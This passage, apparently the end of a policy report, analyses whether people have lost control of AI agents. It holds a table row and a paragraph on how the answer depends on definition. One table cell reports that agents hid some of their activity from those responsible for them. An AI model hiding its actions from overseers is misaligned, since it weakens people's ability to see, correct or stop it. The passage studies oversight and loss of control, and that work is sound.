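| No responsible body has the information, authority and means to intervene | Partly, because the agents hid some of their activity | No |

The answers in the middle column change with the definition, so a statement such as "people have already lost control of AI agents" needs its definition beside it. The answer in the last column is the same in every row, so the Panel's finding does not depend on its choice of definition. The finding is also modest, because stopping one group of agents cannot prove that people will be able to stop more capable ones. It gives governments a reason to test their safeguards against more capable agents, but no estimate of how likely those safeguards are to fail.
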